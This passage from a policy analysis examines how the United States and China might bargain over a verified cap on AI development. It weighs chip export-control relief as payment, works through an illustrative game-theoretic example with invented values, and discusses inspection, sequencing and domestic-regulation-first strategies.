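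Kokotajlo thinks that Americans are more likely than the Chinese to take losing control of AI seriously, but that the United States is also more likely to refuse a deal because it is ahead. If he is right, Beijing might be the one to offer something, such as a long-term supply of rare earths, in return for limits on American AI. There is no public sign that Beijing has considered this, which suggests that it does not want limits very badly either.

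American voters could change Washington's position. KSL reports that in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI down, and 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A president who acted on those views would face the objection House Speaker Mike Johnson raised that month, that heavy regulation would mean losing the race to China. The easiest answer would be a promise from Beijing to hold back too. Public pressure for domestic rules could therefore lead Washington to seek a Chinese commitment, and Beijing could ask for more in return.

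### How long Beijing could wait

Beijing has reasons to think it can gain by waiting. A contributor to ChinaFile in September 2025 saw a pattern of "a lot of giving by Washington and tough responses from Beijing". Trump had blocked a stopover by Taiwan's president, halted arms sales to the island and let Nvidia sell chips to China. On the day Trump signed an order approving the TikTok deal, Beijing did not confirm the deal and added six more American companies to its sanctions lists.

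Washington might get Beijing to accept AI limits through pressure instead of concessions, as Mark Beall, a former head of AI strategy at the Pentagon, argues in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. He thinks the 2024 Geneva talks produced nothing because the United States had no leverage, and that it has leverage now. When he met Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists in China, they could name American policies and the sponsors of individual bills. Each time, they complained first about export controls, then about limits on rented computing power, then about the Entity List. After that, they asked to discuss managing risk instead of competition.

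Beall takes this as proof that the pressure is working. It also reads like a list of what Beijing might ask for in return for AI limits. When Beall remarked that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI came three days after a new chip rule, but like the 2015 cyber promise, it was easy to make and hard to check. A cap on AI would need China's regular cooperation for years. If China signed under pressure, its officials could delay visas for inspectors, argue about which buildings counted as data centres, and wait for a US president with other priorities.

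### An invented price

An example with invented numbers shows how these claims combine. Suppose a verified cap is worth +6 to the United States and −2 to China. The −2 fits Chinese leaders who think they have a 60% chance of winning the race and see no safety gain from a cap. Full relief from chip controls is worth +5 to China and −3 to the United States, and the two sides can agree on any share of it.

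Full relief is worth 5 to China, which breaks even at 2, so it will accept any share above 40%. The United States still gains 6 − 3 = 3 if it grants full relief, the same as China. At 50% relief, the United States gains 4.5 and China gains 0.5.

Now suppose Washington puts the harm from full relief at 20, because its officials think the chips would go to the Chinese military. The 40% that China needs would then do 8 in harm, more than the cap is worth to Washington. Washington would offer at most 30%, so no share would satisfy both sides. With the other values unchanged, a deal becomes impossible once the harm from full relief reaches 15. Friedman's complaint about Plan A, that the terms that would attract Beijing would put off Washington, describes this case.

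Finally, suppose China values the cap at +1, perhaps because its leaders have lowered their odds to 45%, or because they still put them at 60% but see a safety gain worth 3. China would then sign without any relief.

| Value of the cap to China | Cost of full relief to the United States | Shares of relief both would accept |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | Above 40%, up to all of it |
| −2 | 20 | None |
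| +1 | 3 | Any share, including zero |
| +1 | 20 | From zero up to 30% |

China may ask for payment even if it would accept a cap without any. If full relief costs Washington 3, American negotiators would rather grant all of it than lose the cap, and Chinese negotiators can work that out. Splitting the gains evenly would give China 62.5% of full relief and leave each side with about 4.1. Beijing also has less to lose if talks break down, since a cap without relief is worth 6 to Washington and only 1 to Beijing. Washington could refuse to pay, because China would be giving up something it wanted by walking away. But only Beijing knows whether a cap without relief is worth +1 or −2 to it, and if the value is +1, its negotiators have good reason to act as though it were −2.

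China has asked for money before joining a treaty in the past. It stayed out of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although the damage would have harmed people in China too. In 1990 richer countries created a fund to help poorer ones replace the chemicals. They budgeted $160 million for the first three years and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991. It was poor then and planned to make many more refrigerators, so its refusal was believable and its request for money was easy to defend. A refusal to limit AI would not be quite as believable, and a request for money would not be quite as easy to defend.

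### How inspection changes the cost of relief

In this example, whether a deal is possible depends on how much Washington loses by granting relief, and that loss depends mostly on what China could do with the chips. Without inspections, American officials have to assume the worst. Under a verified cap, imported chips would go to declared data centres where monitors could detect a forbidden training run. Suppose this reduces Washington's loss under full relief from 20 to 3. A deal that was impossible now works at any share of relief above 40%, although Washington is offering the same chips.

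Engineers could further reduce what Washington would give up by selling chips to China. Kokotajlo describes chips that would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. If Washington held the codes, it could disable the chips almost as easily as it can revoke an export licence. He admits that either side might suspect a hack or a hidden back door.

Monitored chips would also be worth less to Beijing. If full relief under inspection were worth only +3 to China, China would need two-thirds of that relief to break even, which Washington could still accept. The more serious problem is that monitoring works best for finished chips, the form of relief Beijing seems to want least, and would do little for lithography machines.

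The two governments would disagree about whether inspection or relief should come first, because Washington's loss from granting relief falls to 3 only once inspectors are at work. If Washington delivered 40% of the relief beforehand and the cap never followed, it would lose 8 and get nothing. If Beijing accepted the cap first and Washington then withheld relief, China would lose 2, and American officials would know where its data centres were. Both governments could worry about these outcomes without suspecting bad faith, because a vote in Congress could be enough to stop the deal partway.

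### Relief first

Washington has already relaxed some chip export controls without asking China to limit AI in return. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue, which Fortune (2025) said turned export controls into "something like a bargaining chip". When it allowed H200 sales that December, FDD (2025), a Washington research institute that favours strict controls, warned of a "deleterious precedent for future negotiations".

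Kokotajlo gives a reason to move first on chips anyway. He thinks export controls have probably made cooperation less likely, and the reason that worries him most is smuggling. Chips that enter China illegally may be in places that even the Chinese government does not know about. Beijing could then want a deal, declare every chip it knew of, and still be unable to prove that it was complying. At a third of their theoretical speed, 10,000 missing H200s could carry out 10^24 operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, in about three and a half days. Kokotajlo would either repeal the controls or enforce them properly. Relief on finished chips would make a later count easier because legal sales leave records, but it would not help find chips already smuggled in.

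If China received relief first, it would then have a reason to refuse the cap. In the invented example, it would already have relief worth 5, and accepting the cap would leave it with 3. Washington could threaten only to stop future shipments, and Bresnick thinks Chinese leaders expect that anyway.

### Limits first

Washington would prefer China to accept the cap and the inspectors before it gets any relief. The 1997 nuclear agreement worked roughly this way, but this time China would be opening its own data centres to inspection.

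Once the cap was in force, Washington would gain 6 if it gave Beijing nothing in return, but only 3 if it delivered everything it had promised. Beijing could punish a broken promise by leaving the cap, but the inspectors would still know what they had seen. A government that thinks about war over Taiwan would see a list of its data centres as a list of targets. The United States would take the same risk if it opened its own sites to inspection, and its military would probably object just as strongly.

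### Matched steps that either side can undo

The two sides could instead divide the exchange into rounds. If there were ten, with a tenth of the relief and a tenth of the cap in each, both countries would gain 0.3 per round. If China took the first instalment of relief and walked away, it would gain 0.5, compared with 3 for staying to the end. It would gain much less by cheating than if all the relief came at once.

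In the last round, China would again be tempted to skip its step, because it could get 0.5 by skipping it and only 0.3 by taking it. Washington, expecting this, might hold back the final instalment, and then the round before it would become the last. The usual remedy is to have no last round. Memory chips, licences and machine servicing suit an open-ended exchange better than a single delivery does, because Chinese companies would need them again the next year.

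A cap is harder to split into stages than a shipment of goods. If inspectors covered a tenth of China's data centres, developers would train their models in the rest. The early rounds could trade relief for chip counts and visits, but the limit itself would eventually have to start everywhere at once, and Washington would want to still hold most of the relief at that point. Some early steps would also be permanent, since Beijing could not take back a map of its data centres if Washington later stopped sending memory chips.

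According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo compares what he has in mind to the American–Soviet alliance in the Second World War. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, settling who does what and when, while still spying on each other. Matched steps would need similar staff to decide whether each round was complete, but even the planned incident channel has no publicly named staff.

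### Regulating at home and inviting China to match

The United States could also begin without a deal. Since publishing Plan A, Kokotajlo has come to partly agree with a critic, Richard Ngo, who argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than rivalry does. Kokotajlo now thinks Washington should regulate its own companies first and then see what China does. If China raced ahead recklessly, Washington could propose the full agreement.

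His example of a first rule would let the leading companies use at most 20% of their computing power for research and training, with the rest serving customers. He thinks research and training now take about half, so the rule would cut that use by 60%. He guesses that this would slow AI progress by 25% to 50% and be easy to enforce, because inspectors would need only a rough idea of what each data centre was doing.

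Limits on American companies could let China catch up. If American progress halved and Chinese progress did not slow, an eight-month gap would close in 16 months. If American progress slowed by 25%, the gap would close in 32 months. Kokotajlo expects it to close much more slowly, because Chinese developers copy American ideas, distil American models and, he assumes, benefit from spying, so slowing American companies would slow them too. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that concern for safety affects the race so little that "even the sign is uncertain". His argument is less reassuring when applied to a rule that takes away more than half of the computing power for research.

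If Washington limited its own AI first, it could avoid the question of payment initially, since it would be asking China only to do the same. But it would also be giving Beijing American restraint, for which Beijing might have made concessions, before Beijing had agreed to anything. Washington could keep some leverage by making the restraint conditional. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and the test ban followed within two months. President Nixon gave up biological weapons unconditionally in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 but then secretly expanded its programme. Inspectors would have to check Chinese data centres before anyone could conclude that China had matched the American limits.

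### Widening the lead first

McGuire would instead tighten the controls. He sees three ways to change Beijing's unwillingness to negotiate in good faith. Washington could loosen its controls and hope that China behaves well, tighten them until China falls much further behind, or wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. He rejects the first as a bet on Chinese goodwill and the third as a bet on a terrible disaster. Under his plan, Washington would keep talking to Beijing about safety while it tightened the controls, but would refuse to discuss chips.

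The invented odds support him up to a point. If a lead of 18 or 24 months cut Chinese leaders' estimate of their chances of winning from 60% to 30%, racing would be worth −4 to them, and a tie would be a gain of 4 over racing. They would then have little reason to hold out for payment, provided they trusted the tie to last. But Beijing would respond in the meantime, and it could restrict rare earths again long before the gap grew that large.

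McGuire's history is less helpful to his case. He notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that the hotline and the test ban followed within nine months. The United States was far ahead in long-range missiles at the time. Neither agreement capped the Soviet arsenal, and Moscow spent the next decade building missiles before accepting a limit on them in 1972, when it had more launchers than the United States. If China behaved the same way, a wide American lead would soon produce a better hotline and perhaps a ban on a few dangerous uses, but China would not accept a cap until it had caught up.

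A wide American lead would also change what Washington wanted. Kokotajlo expects the leading country to think everything is fine and carry on. With a two-year lead, American leaders would have more to lose from a cap that let China catch up, and the +6 in the example could fall to zero. China might then be willing to sign without payment, but the United States might no longer want a deal.
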